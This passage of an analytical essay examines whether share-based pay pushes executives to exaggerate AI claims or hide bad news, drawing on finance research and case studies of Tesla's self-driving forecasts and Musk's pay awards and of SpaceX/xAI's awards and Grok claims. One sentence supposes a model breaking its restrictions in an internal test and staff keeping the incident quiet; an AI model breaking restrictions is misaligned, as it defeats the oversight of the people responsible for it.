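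He then examined the role of pay, treating the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 as a sudden increase in the reward for talking about AI. He compared companies whose chief executives were in the top fifth by delta with those in the bottom fifth. After the launch, AI talk rose by 0.88 standard deviations more in the high-delta group. AI hiring rose by only 0.04 standard deviations more, which was not statistically significant. The two groups' trends had not differed significantly over the previous year.

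In the poster's figures, one standard deviation more AI talk went with a 0.2 per cent higher share price over the three days around the call, but within a year the gain had become a loss of 1.9 per cent, so a leader would have profited only by selling early. Companies also sharply increased their AI talk, without hiring more AI staff, on calls in the week before they sold new shares, and investors rewarded that talk about seven times as much as at other times. This fits Bebchuk and Bar-Gill's point that an inflated price helps a company raise money even if its leader sells nothing.

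Part of this has innocent explanations. Chief executives usually have the highest deltas at valuable companies, which may have had more to say about ChatGPT. Li adjusts for size, but that does not rule out large companies reacting differently to the launch. His measure of talk was also zero in at least three-quarters of the observations, so a few companies that talked a lot could account for much of the result. Since he did not measure vega, he cannot tell whether options or plain shares were responsible.

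Li left out technology companies because he wanted to study businesses that use AI rather than sell it. Hiring would be a poor test of honesty at frontier developers anyway, since they do employ AI researchers. For a comparable test, researchers could compare what each developer said about a model with what outsiders measured after its release, and check whether the gap grew when leaders had more to gain from the share price. Until someone does this, Li's study is evidence that share pay can encourage exaggerated talk about AI, but not that it has done so at the companies building the most capable models.

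### Bad news that arrives late

Researchers cannot directly observe the bad news that managers withhold, so they look for signs of it in share prices. Suppose a manager learns of three setbacks over three months, each of which would cut the share price by 2 per cent. If she announces each one as it comes, the price falls by 2 per cent three times. If she waits for the third before announcing them all, it falls by about 6 per cent in a day. If she also announces good news immediately, and each piece raises the price by 2 per cent, researchers will see larger falls than rises.

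Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, found this pattern and concluded that managers on average delay bad news. According to *The Effect of News*, a review from the Taiwanese university NYCU, the study looked at price reactions to dividend changes and managers' profit forecasts, and ruled out four competing explanations. The conclusion still depends on assumptions about how investors react. The pattern could also arise if bad news were bigger than good news, or if investors overreacted to bad news.

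Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?*, tried to measure the hidden news more directly, using short interest as a proxy. Short interest is the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold to bet on a fall in price, and the researchers removed the part that other factors explain. When the remaining short interest was higher, suggesting more private bad news, managers disclosed less bad news. Two different methods therefore provide evidence that managers tend to withhold bad news.

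The SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure, which since 2000 has barred companies from tipping off favoured investors before everyone else, may have helped a little. Kothari and colleagues found a smaller gap between price falls and rises after the rule came in. But according to the University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, Stephen Baginski, Lisa Hinson and David Koo later found that managers had begun to forecast ranges instead of single figures around the same time. They concluded that earlier researchers had missed this change and overstated the rule's effect. Bad news still came late, in a vaguer form. An AI company whose timeline is slipping could similarly replace a predicted year with "this decade".

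The link between delay and pay is less certain. In *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures*, Cheng, Cho and Kim describe mixed evidence. One 2003 study found that managers with more equity disclosed more voluntarily, while results from Kothari and colleagues suggest that fear of a short-term price drop makes managers hide bad news. Cheng, Cho and Kim suspect that the vesting period explains the difference. A leader who cannot sell shares for years gains little from hiding bad news that will come out before then.

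Research on share-price crashes provides more direct evidence about pay. If managers hide bad news until they no longer can, it should all come out at once and the share price should collapse. Kim, Li and Zhang (2011) tested this in *CFOs versus CEOs*, using US companies from 1993 to 2009. Crashes were more likely where the chief financial officer's options gained more from a rise in the share price. They found only weak evidence of the same link for the chief executive's options. They base their explanation on Benmelech and colleagues' model of hidden slowdowns.

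The contrast between the two executives suggests that the incentives of whoever controls the information matter most. At a frontier developer, that may be the people who hold the test results and incident logs. However, crashes are weak evidence of withheld news, because a crash can also follow bad news that nobody knew in advance. *The Nature of Stock Price Crash Risk* (Bhojraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reopens the question of whether crashes reflect withheld news at all or just ordinary uncertainty. Vesting periods also seem to matter. *CEO Equity Incentive Duration and Expected Crash Risk* (2019) used option prices to estimate how much investors feared a crash, and found less fear where the chief executive's equity took longer to vest.

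Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, describes a study in which Jonathan Rogers, Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman looked for industries whose companies had all kept quiet about a shared problem without explicitly agreeing to do so. They found only 11 to 18 likely cases among 735 combinations of industry and year, but these were more common in industries with large equity incentives. Such cases may be rare because any one company could end the silence by disclosing the problem. Frontier AI developers could share such a problem if progress slowed for all of them, or if one kind of safety failure affected all their models.

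These findings apply best to companies that hide slow technical progress. Investors eventually learn of it when a model disappoints customers or is never released, just as they eventually see a weak quarter in the accounts. A safety incident inside a laboratory may never become public. This makes it more attractive to hide than poor sales, and researchers who look for sudden falls in share prices will not detect an incident that stays hidden.

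### Recalls and injuries

Share pay may also affect whether a product is safe, and a false statement about safety matters more when the product is unsafe. Boards grant options partly to persuade cautious chief executives to take more risk. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study in which Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame examined whether some of this risk extends to the products. They studied two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates closely. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, they included companies with at least $10 million in sales and in assets, and averaged the share of the chief executive's pay that came in options over two years. Companies where this share was higher were more likely to have a product recall, and they had more recalls.

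Innovative companies may pay more in options and also sell newer products that fail more often, so the options may not cause the recalls. Recalls are also an awkward measure of safety. Carelessness gives a company more faults to recall, but companies usually start recalls voluntarily, so a secretive company may recall fewer of them. According to a summary by North Carolina State University, the link between options and recalls was weaker when the chief executive was a founder or had been in the job for a long time. That makes the study a poorer guide to AI companies still run by their founders.

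If the effect is real, it concerns the decision to release a model more than what the company says afterwards. An AI company that pays its leader mainly in options would likely be more willing to release a model after less testing. Outsiders would find this hard to confirm, because an AI developer can often correct a model on its own servers without telling anyone, whereas a drug maker has to recall a faulty batch from pharmacies.

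Pressure from the stock market can also make a company less safe when nobody's pay contract mentions safety. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at companies that just met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts with injuries at other companies. Results that close to the forecast often mean that managers worked hard to reach it. Their own account of the study, *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017), describes a sample of 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies. Rates of injury and illness were 5 to 15 per cent higher in periods when a company just met or barely beat its forecast. OHS Insider, a workplace-safety publication, puts the unadjusted rates at about one worker in 24 at these companies and one in 27 at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them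 comfortably.

The companies that just reached their forecasts had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include safety training and maintenance. Caskey and Ozel did not measure executives' pay, so their study shows only how pressure over results might affect workers' safety. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2018) partly fill this gap. They found that research and investment grew more slowly when more of the chief executive's equity was due to vest, although the effect was small, at an annualised 0.2 per cent for a one-standard-deviation increase in vesting equity.

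Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. Those companies invested more in safety and were more likely to put safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract. Scrutiny from analysts and pressure to meet a financial target can therefore have opposite effects on safety.

Skipping tests on a model before release, like skipping factory maintenance, saves money immediately and usually does no visible harm for a while. A listed AI company will face pressure to meet profit forecasts, and a private one may face pressure to meet a promised launch date or finish a new model that a funding round depends on. The injury research makes it plausible that companies cut safety work under such pressure. It does not show that they then lie about it, though a leader who has cut testing will have more to hide.

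### Options for the staff

Employees often know about false accounts or a dangerous product before outsiders do. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether share pay keeps them quiet. Exposing the company would cut its share price, so an employee with many options would lose money by speaking out.

One study examined 663 companies that had faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. According to Fortune (2017), these companies issued 14 per cent more stock options during the periods of alleged misreporting. They granted ordinary employees more options than comparison companies did, and more than they themselves did in other years. Those that made larger grants were also more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

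Managers may have had reasons for granting the options other than keeping employees quiet. A company with an inflated share price may appear to be growing fast, and so hire more people and give them options. Sloan's *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asks for further work to rule out other explanations. The sample contains only companies that were sued, so it may leave out those where options silenced employees completely.

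Options might also lead ordinary employees to help manipulate profits. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that increases in employees' options were associated with more manipulation through business decisions, such as postponing spending, but not through accounting estimates. This may be because employees can influence spending and sales but rarely decide how the company accounts for them. The association was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely.

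The findings about staff may matter most for safety incidents. When a model breaks its restrictions in an internal test, the only people who know may be a few researchers with most of their savings in the company's shares. Publishing the incident could cost them a lot of money, even if their chief executive owns no shares. Staff at a private company also need its permission to sell, and under OpenAI's former exit agreements, departing employees risked losing even vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company.

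## Tesla: pay tied to market value and self-driving promises

Elon Musk has forecast self-driving cars since the mid-2010s, and throughout that time his pay at Tesla has depended on the company's market value. No other company has as long a record of making AI claims under this kind of pay. Tesla is a carmaker rather than a frontier AI developer, but its investors face a similar problem because much of its value depends on AI products it has barely begun to sell.

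### The 2018 award and the Delaware courts

In 2018 Tesla's board gave Musk stock options in 12 parts in place of a salary and cash bonus. The first part required a market value of $100 billion, and each later one required another $50 billion, up to $650 billion. Tesla also had to reach revenue and profit targets, none of which concerned self-driving. Tesla met all of the goals, although according to *进账“一个比尔·盖茨”！马斯克行权获7800亿元账面收益* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻, the company was worth less than $60 billion in 2018 and many investors thought the goals almost impossible.

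Richard Tornetta, an investor with nine Tesla shares, sued over the award. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in 2024 that Musk controlled Tesla and had failed to prove that the award, initially valued at around $56 billion, was fair to the company (O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). The judge cancelled the award and found that Tesla had misled shareholders before their vote by describing directors with close ties to Musk as independent. Shareholders approved the award again in June 2024, but she ruled that a vote held after the trial came too late.

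The Delaware Supreme Court restored the whole award in December 2025. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) gives two reasons. Cancelling the award could not return both sides to where they had started, because Musk had already done the work. The lower court also should not have expected the defendants to propose an alternative remedy. The plaintiff received $1 in damages, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors were liable, and according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point* they chose to rule more narrowly, on the remedy. This left open whether Tesla's directors had been independent enough to set Musk's pay.

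Musk exercised the options on 16 June 2026, paying $23.34 a share when the market price was $404.66. 鞭牛士Bianews' *马斯克从特斯拉获得1160亿美元账面激励* (2026), which relays a report by the electric-vehicle site Electrek, puts his paper gain at about $116 billion. He sold none of the shares on the market and cannot sell them before January 2028.

### What the 2025 award pays for

Tesla's shareholders approved a much larger award in November 2025, with about 77 per cent of the votes. Meridian notes that the two main firms that advise shareholders on voting, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, had recommended rejecting it. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) contains the full agreement and part of the proxy statement, the document Tesla sent to shareholders before the vote. Musk can earn up to 423.7 million shares in 12 equal tranches, each about one per cent of the company. The first requires a market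 value of $2 trillion. The next nine each require another $500 billion, and the last two another $1 trillion each, ending at $8.5 trillion.

Each tranche also requires one more operational goal than the last, so the first needs any one of 12 goals and the twelfth needs all of them. Four goals concern products, and the other eight are levels of adjusted EBITDA (roughly, profit before interest, tax, depreciation and share pay) from $50 billion to $400 billion a year. The last two tranches also require a plan for Musk's succession.

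To meet a milestone, Tesla's market value has to average at least that amount over both the previous six months and the previous 30 days, so a brief jump barely helps. An $800 billion rise that lasted a single day would raise the six-month average by only about $6 billion. But the same rise could be enough if it lasted three months. A company worth $1.6 trillion for three months and $2.4 trillion for the next three would meet a $2 trillion milestone. A forecast made in July about what will happen by December can support the share price for about that long before anyone can check it.

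A market-value milestone counts permanently once Tesla reaches it, and Tesla can meet the matching operational goal years later. Suppose excitement about robotaxis takes Tesla's market value past $2 trillion in 2027 and the value then falls. Musk could still earn the first tranche in 2032 if Tesla delivers its 20 millionth car that year.

Musk would not necessarily profit from it. When the shares vest, he must give up $334.09 for each one, the price on the day of the grant, in cash or in shares. Meridian points out that this makes the award work like a stock appreciation right, which pays only the rise in the share price. So although Tesla calls the award restricted stock, it behaves more like an option, with a high vega (sensitivity to volatility). On Meridian's share count, the first tranche would be worth about $10 billion if Tesla were still worth $2 trillion at vesting, about $4.6 billion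 if its value had fallen to $1.5 trillion, and nothing if the share price were back at $334.09, far below the price needed to reach the milestone.

Musk can vote the shares as soon as the directors certify that he has earned them, although he cannot sell them for years. He has said that he wants more than 25 per cent of the votes and that he might otherwise develop some AI products outside Tesla. He had 19.9 per cent after the June 2026 exercise. Late vesting does little to reduce the reward for a temporary peak in market value if the recipient cares more about control than money.

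### Who counts the robotaxis

The product goals depend heavily on definitions.

| Goal | What counts |
|---|---|
| 20 million vehicles | All Tesla vehicles delivered since the company began |
| 10 million active FSD subscriptions | A daily average over three months, including one-off purchases but not free trials; one user with two subscriptions counts twice |
| 1 million bots | Any mobile AI product except a vehicle, delivered since the grant |
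| 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation | A daily average over three months of vehicles that use FSD to carry passengers "without a human driver in the vehicle" |

FSD stands for Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for its driving software. The award defines it as an advanced driving system that can provide "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". This definition does not require the car to drive without supervision, so the version that needs a driver to watch the road would probably count. Musk could therefore meet the subscription goal without Tesla ever delivering a car that drives itself. Strong claims about the software would help him earn the award by raising the share price and selling subscriptions.

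The robotaxi definition is stricter, but it leaves unclear whether a Tesla employee in the passenger seat with a stop button counts as a driver, and how much help a remote operator may give. The goal also sets no limit on crashes. One car can count towards three goals at once, as a delivered vehicle, a subscription and a robotaxi.

A majority of the disinterested directors on Tesla's board, or on a committee of it, decides whether Musk has met each goal. These directors have final authority to "interpret, count and calculate" the results, as long as they act in good faith. The profit goals use figures from Tesla's published accounts, which an outside firm audits. For the subscription and robotaxi goals, the directors will have to rely largely on the company's own records.

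The Delaware Supreme Court left open whether these directors are independent enough. Tesla named board chair Robyn Denholm as one of two disinterested directors on the committee that handled Musk's pay in 2025. She had earlier called the money she made from her own Tesla options life-changing. Directors paid in shares also gain when investors' confidence in robotaxis raises the share price.

Shareholders would find it hard to challenge a generous count. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, and its bylaws now require an investor to hold three per cent of the shares, worth more than $40 billion at the June 2026 share price, before suing on the company's behalf. Tornetta's nine shares would not have met that threshold. Shareholders voted down a proposal to repeal it at the 2025 meeting.

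Musk can bypass the agreement's operational goals in two ways. From September 2028, he can earn tranches without meeting the required number of goals if an event outside Tesla's control, such as a new law or a regulator's enforcement policy, has seriously hindered FSD, bots or robotaxis. Tesla's market value must then also pass a one-year average test. Musk could therefore be paid even if a safety regulator kept Tesla's robotaxis off the road, as long as investors' optimism kept the market value high enough. A takeover or merger that counts as a change in control removes both the operational goals and the averaging. According to 鞭牛士Bianews, a merger with SpaceX, where Musk has separate market-value awards, could trigger part of the payment.

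### The case that Musk earns nothing without results

Denholm defended the award in a press interview that Tesla filed with the SEC: "He gets nothing if he doesn’t perform against the goals." Tesla's *Third-Party Commentary* collects similar arguments from investors and academics. Robert Miller, a law professor at George Mason University, calculated that Musk would receive about 14 per cent of the value he created if he raised Tesla's market value from $1.4 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and asked who else would do it for less. Joe Grundfest of Stanford pointed out that investors who dislike the deal can sell.

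The 2018 award gives this argument some support. Tesla's *2018 CEO Performance Award* says that annual production rose from 254,530 vehicles in 2018 to 1,845,985 in 2023, and that a loss of $2.2 billion became a profit of $15.0 billion. Forecasts alone could not have produced growth on that scale. Tesla's market value fell below $400 billion around the start of 2023, well after it had passed the $650 billion milestone, but by June 2026 it was roughly $1.4 trillion, so investors who held on through the fall did very well.

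The defence is most convincing for the later tranches of the 2025 award. A company worth $8.5 trillion with $400 billion of EBITDA would be valued at about 21 times its EBITDA, which requires huge earnings as well as optimism. Tesla was worth about $1 trillion when it designed the award, or about 77 times its EBITDA of $13 billion. But the first four tranches require no increase in profit if Musk meets the four product goals.

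The first tranche is the easiest to earn without progress in AI. According to the article that Tesla filed with Denholm's interview, an average of 1.2 million vehicles a year through 2035 would meet the car goal. Tesla was already making more than that in 2023. The hard part is reaching a $2 trillion market value, which could depend on what investors believe about self-driving. "Nothing without results" is a fair description of the award only if a high share price counts as a result.

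### The forecasts and what happened

Musk's self-driving forecasts were specific enough to check.

| When he spoke | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020 |
| January 2022 | Self-driving safer than a human that year | Drivers still had to supervise the software at the end of 2022 |
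| January 2025 | A paid driverless service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 | It opened that month with a safety monitor in each car |
| 2025 | A robotaxi fleet of 500 by the end of the year | About 20 cars were running without monitors in June 2026 |
| Mid-2025 | A service for about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Tesla was carrying passengers only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with staff in the cars |

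The last forecast comes from an earnings call transcribed by AlphaStreet. On the same call, Musk said that Tesla was being very cautious but that the number of vehicles would grow at a "hyper exponential rate". *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), an article for China's National Business Daily, reports that Texas had registered 42 Tesla robotaxis by June 2026, compared with 577 for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company.

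Whenever Musk got a date wrong, it was too early. Honest, unbiased guesses should sometimes have been too late. His most accurate forecast, for Austin, got the month right, but Tesla opened a weaker service than he had described, and passengers could not ride without a monitor until January 2026. A company can often meet a deadline this way when it also decides what counts as meeting it.

### The service in late 2026

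Tesla now has a driverless taxi service, and it has grown quickly since the summer. The company reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million at an event on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By 2 December it was claiming 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, is carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and will start in Miami on 10 December. By comparison, Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles.

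Tesla's own figures are hard to compare. Between late July and early September, the fleet added about 14,000 unsupervised miles a day. It would have needed to average about 100,000 a day to reach 10 million by December on the same measure. The fleet may have grown that fast, or "autonomous" may include miles with a monitor on board. Kothari could not tell which, because Tesla gave no details. Even in August, months after Tesla had advertised rides without monitors, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous.

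Tesla's safety claims raise a similar problem. On the July earnings call, its head of AI said the fleet had driven those 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla can decide which incidents are "notable", and the claim covers only cars without monitors. Federal data cited by 刘 list 17 known crashes in the Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026, all involving cars with a monitor inside. Two of the crashes caused minor injuries.

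Even if the claim is accurate, 380,000 miles is too short a distance to show much. Having no incidents over that distance rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one per 127,000 miles. US drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. The record was therefore consistent with a fleet several times worse than human drivers or much better. An investor who heard "zero" on an earnings call could easily have taken it as stronger evidence than it was.

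### Lawsuits and the California regulator

The investors who sued Tesla and Musk over statements about self-driving lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2025, before they could demand internal documents. No court has therefore examined what Tesla's engineers were telling Musk when he made his forecasts, which would be the best evidence of whether he believed the forecasts.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had more success, because it did not need to prove that anyone meant to deceive. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. It dropped the suspension in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California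 advertising, and the case did not affect Musk's pay.

Car buyers have a separate case about hardware. Tesla's website claimed that vehicles sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. This was a claim about what the hardware could already support rather than a forecast, but buyers could not test it until the software existed. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the software, which seems inconsistent with the original claim.

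In 2025 a federal judge allowed thousands of California buyers to sue Tesla together, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 16 October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges held that the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the statement. They did not decide whether it was false. Tesla denies the claims, and the case continues. But few people will pay for a lawsuit over the price of one car's software, so the ruling greatly reduces what Tesla stands to lose. This lowers the expected penalty in the earlier inequality, whether or not the company misled anyone.

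### Did the pay cause the forecasts?

Musk's optimism looks more like a habit than a response to the 2018 pay award, since it began earlier. In December 2015 he was already predicting full autonomy within about two years, and he made the Los Angeles to New York forecast in 2016. In 2017 he also set a target of 2024 for the first crewed flights to Mars by SpaceX, which had no public share price to lift. His forecasts did not obviously become bolder after the board granted the award.

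However, Musk also had a strong equity incentive before 2018. He owned about a fifth of Tesla, and a 2012 award gave him options that vested as the company's market value rose. He stood to gain from a higher share price the whole time he ran Tesla and talked about self-driving, so it is impossible to tell from his record alone how much his temperament and his incentives each contributed to what he said.

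Ford and General Motors, which also missed their self-driving targets, offer a rough comparison. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing by 2021, and in 2017 General Motors planned to launch robotaxis in 2019. Neither had given its chief executive an award like Musk's, so much of the early optimism was common to the industry. Musk stands out more because he kept announcing new dates after the old ones had passed. His pay may have encouraged that, but so may his confidence in Tesla's approach or the need to keep selling the software.

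The forecasts often did not lift Tesla's share price in the short run. The shares barely moved the day after the million-robotaxi forecast in April 2019 and fell by almost a third over the next six weeks, though Tesla also reported a large loss the same week as the forecast. They fell by about 9 per cent the day after Musk unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, and rose by about 8 per cent when the Austin service opened in June 2025. Three events are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors had learned to discount Musk's dates. The forecasts could still have supported the price over years by persuading investors to value Tesla as an AI company, which daily price changes would not show.

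Musk's share sales do not fit a simple pattern of talking up the price and then selling. After the 2019 forecast he sold almost nothing for two and a half years, and he bought $25 million of shares when Tesla raised about $2.7 billion from investors in May 2019. Between November 2021 and December 2022 he sold about $39 billion of shares. The 2021 sales largely paid the tax on his 2012 options, and most of the 2022 sales paid for Twitter. The January 2022 forecast is the most suspicious, because he sold about $23 billion of shares later that year and the promised software did not arrive. But he had already been making similar forecasts for years while selling almost no shares.

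The May 2019 fundraising is better evidence of a financial motive. Tesla was short of cash, and the fundraising came less than two weeks after the million-robotaxi forecast. Musk told potential investors on a call that self-driving would make Tesla a $500 billion company. In Bebchuk and Bar-Gill's model, any owner who wants to raise money cheaply faces this temptation, and Musk would have faced it without the 2018 award. Tesla's need for capital may have mattered more than the design of Musk's pay.

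Under the 2025 award, robotaxis and subscriptions now count directly towards Musk's pay. This could encourage Tesla to put cars on the road before they are safe enough, and to exaggerate what they can do. Tesla showed little sign of rushing in the first half of 2026, when Musk said he was waiting for a new version of the software before expanding the fleet. But Tesla had only about 20 driverless cars, so adding a few hundred would have brought him barely closer to the target of a million. The pressure to expand would be much greater at 900,000 cars, when a safety recall could delay a tranche worth tens of billions of dollars.

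## SpaceX and xAI: market-value awards at a frontier AI developer

At SpaceX, Musk has two more awards tied to market value, but he can't receive a payout from either until the company achieves something it considers improbable. SpaceX makes rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. It became a frontier developer in February 2026 when it took over xAI, which makes the Grok models and owns the social network X. In June it sold shares to the public at $135 each, which valued the company at almost $1.8 trillion. According to SpaceX's preliminary prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the AI business accounted for $7.7 billion of the $10.1 billion the company invested in the first quarter of 2026, and made an operating loss of $2.5 billion.

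### Two conditions for every share

| | Mars award | Data-centre award |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Restricted shares | 1 billion | 302 million |
| Tranches | 15 | 12 |
| Market-value milestones | $500 billion to $7.5 trillion | $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion |
| Second condition | A permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants | Data centres away from Earth "capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year" |

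A tranche vests only if SpaceX reaches that tranche's market-value milestone and meets the second condition, and Musk must still work there when the board certifies both. The $7.5 trillion milestone applies only to the last tranche, although Fortune (2026) reported that the Mars shares vest only at that value.

At the offer price, SpaceX had already passed the first three market-value milestones of the Mars award and the first two of the data-centre award. Without the second condition, Musk would have qualified for about 250 million shares, worth $34 billion, from the listing alone. Under the actual terms, he gets nothing until there is a city on Mars or a vast computing network in space, even if investors' enthusiasm for Grok raises SpaceX's market value further.

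The "per year" in the data-centre goal is unclear, because a terawatt is a unit of power, which is already a rate. Data centres that drew 100 terawatts would use nearly 30 times as much electricity as the whole world does now. If the board instead took the goal to mean 100 terawatt-hours a year, about 11 gigawatts would be enough, almost 9,000 times less.

This award replaced a much easier one to earn, which xAI had granted Musk in November 2025. As adjusted for the merger, the earlier award gave him 0.2 per cent of SpaceX for each of 12 valuation milestones, with no data centres required. xAI met the first milestone within ten weeks of the grant, before the merger closed, and Musk received 25 million shares. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled both the award and those shares, which would have been worth $3.4 billion at the offer price. Musk gained votes in the exchange, because the replacement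 shares carry ten votes each and he can vote all of them before they vest.

### What "improbable" means

Under accounting rules, a company starts to record the cost of awards like these once it judges their goals probable. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX judged both goals improbable and had recorded no cost for either new award. Neither goal has a deadline, so this judgment doesn't amount to a forecast that they will never be met. To value the awards to Musk, who was 54, the company assumed a term of 30 years, the midpoint of a range from 10 to 50.

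The judgement also helps SpaceX's reported results. SpaceX valued the shares at between $90 and $96 each, or roughly $120 billion for both awards. If it called the goals probable, it would have to charge much of that against profit, and it lost $4.9 billion in 2025. The accounts are therefore weak evidence of what Musk privately expects.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, SpaceX says it may deploy AI satellites "as early as 2028". This is compatible with the accounting note near the end of the document, because a few working satellites would provide only a tiny fraction of 100 terawatts. But the date is easier to remember than the note, and an investor could conclude that large-scale computing in space is close.

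### The stake Musk already has

Musk's salary is $54,080 a year. Fortune put his existing stake at about 5 billion shares, worth roughly $700 billion at the expected listing price. A one per cent rise from that price would make him about $7 billion richer.

If Musk has a financial motive to mislead investors today, it comes overwhelmingly from the shares he already owns, and the awards add almost nothing to it. Suppose the data-centre goal has a 5 per cent chance of success and SpaceX has already passed every market-value milestone. The award would then be worth about $2 billion on average at the offer price, and a one per cent rise in the share price would add $20 million. The research on false accounts found less to worry about in plain shares than in options, at least while the holder cannot or does not sell.

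The awards matter more for control. The unvested shares carry about a fifth of all SpaceX's votes. Without them, Musk would still have about 78 per cent of the votes instead of 82.4 per cent, but the awards would let him sell far more of his own stake and keep a majority. If other holders kept their shares, he could sell about 94 per cent of the shares he now owns outright and still have more than half the votes. Without the awards, the limit would be about 69 per cent. After such a sale he would still run the company, but the argument that a large owner suffers most when a lie comes out would no longer apply to him. Nothing suggests that he plans to do this, and it would greatly reduce his financial stake in a business he clearly believes in.

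SpaceX's other executives have awards that could pay much sooner. The chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, holds 4 million performance options with a fixed price of $19.40. They originally depended on free cash flow, which falls when a company builds data centres. In January 2026 the board switched the test to adjusted EBITDA, which excludes the cost of building data centres and their depreciation. Every $10 billion of adjusted EBITDA now earns him options worth about $43 million at the offer price. The new test gives him a reason to classify running costs as investment. Earlier research linked share-price crashes more strongly to finance chiefs' options than to chief executives'.

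### Claims about Grok and the AI business

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said it was better than PhD level in every subject on academic questions. Anyone with access could test that claim, and Grok 4 did lead several public benchmarks at the time, although exams test only a narrow part of what a researcher does. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the version of the prospectus published in May, also presents Grok as a frontier model and cites its results on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. But SpaceX acknowledges in the risk section that it has few AI customers compared with some competitors, and that Grok's downloads and use have sometimes fallen.

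Musk's release dates for Grok have been too early, though by much less than his self-driving dates. In 2024 he forecast Grok 3 for the end of that year, and it came out in February 2025. In 2025 he forecast Grok 5 for the end of the year, and it had not appeared by then. xAI had no public share price to lift, but in 2025 it sold about $18 billion of preferred shares to investors other than SpaceX, and the share price rose from $36.56 to $75.46 between one series and the next. This gave its owners the fundraising motive that Bebchuk and Bar-Gill describe, but short delays are so common in software that the dates alone do not show that the motive affected his forecasts.

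The company's tone changed after the listing. In August 2026, when SpaceX reported its first results as a public company, Musk forecast $1 trillion of revenue by 2030, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) put quarterly revenue at $7.81 billion, up 92 per cent. Even if revenue kept growing that fast, it would reach an annual rate of only about $425 billion by mid-2030.

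Executives also promised in August that each AI investment would pay for itself within a year. Two months earlier, SpaceX had told investors in its prospectus to expect "a multi-year investment horizon" before the AI business made a sustained profit on the company's preferred measure. Both statements could be true, because SpaceX rents computing power to other companies, including Anthropic, and a data centre with a paying tenant may recover its cost quickly while Grok keeps losing money. But the August promise sounds much better. The law may have encouraged the difference, because its protection for forecasts can cover earnings calls but not an IPO.

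SpaceX's share price fell by as much as 11 per cent despite the bolder forecasts, after the company revealed that its capital spending had jumped to $18.4 billion. A lock-up was due to end later that week, freeing insiders to sell about $101 billion of shares. Lock-ups often end just after an earnings report, so the timing, though it looks suspicious, does not show that anyone planned the forecasts around the sales.

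### Grok's harmful images

Around the start of 2026, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. On 14 January Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, "literally zero". His denial did not cover sexualised images of adults, or of children who were partly clothed.

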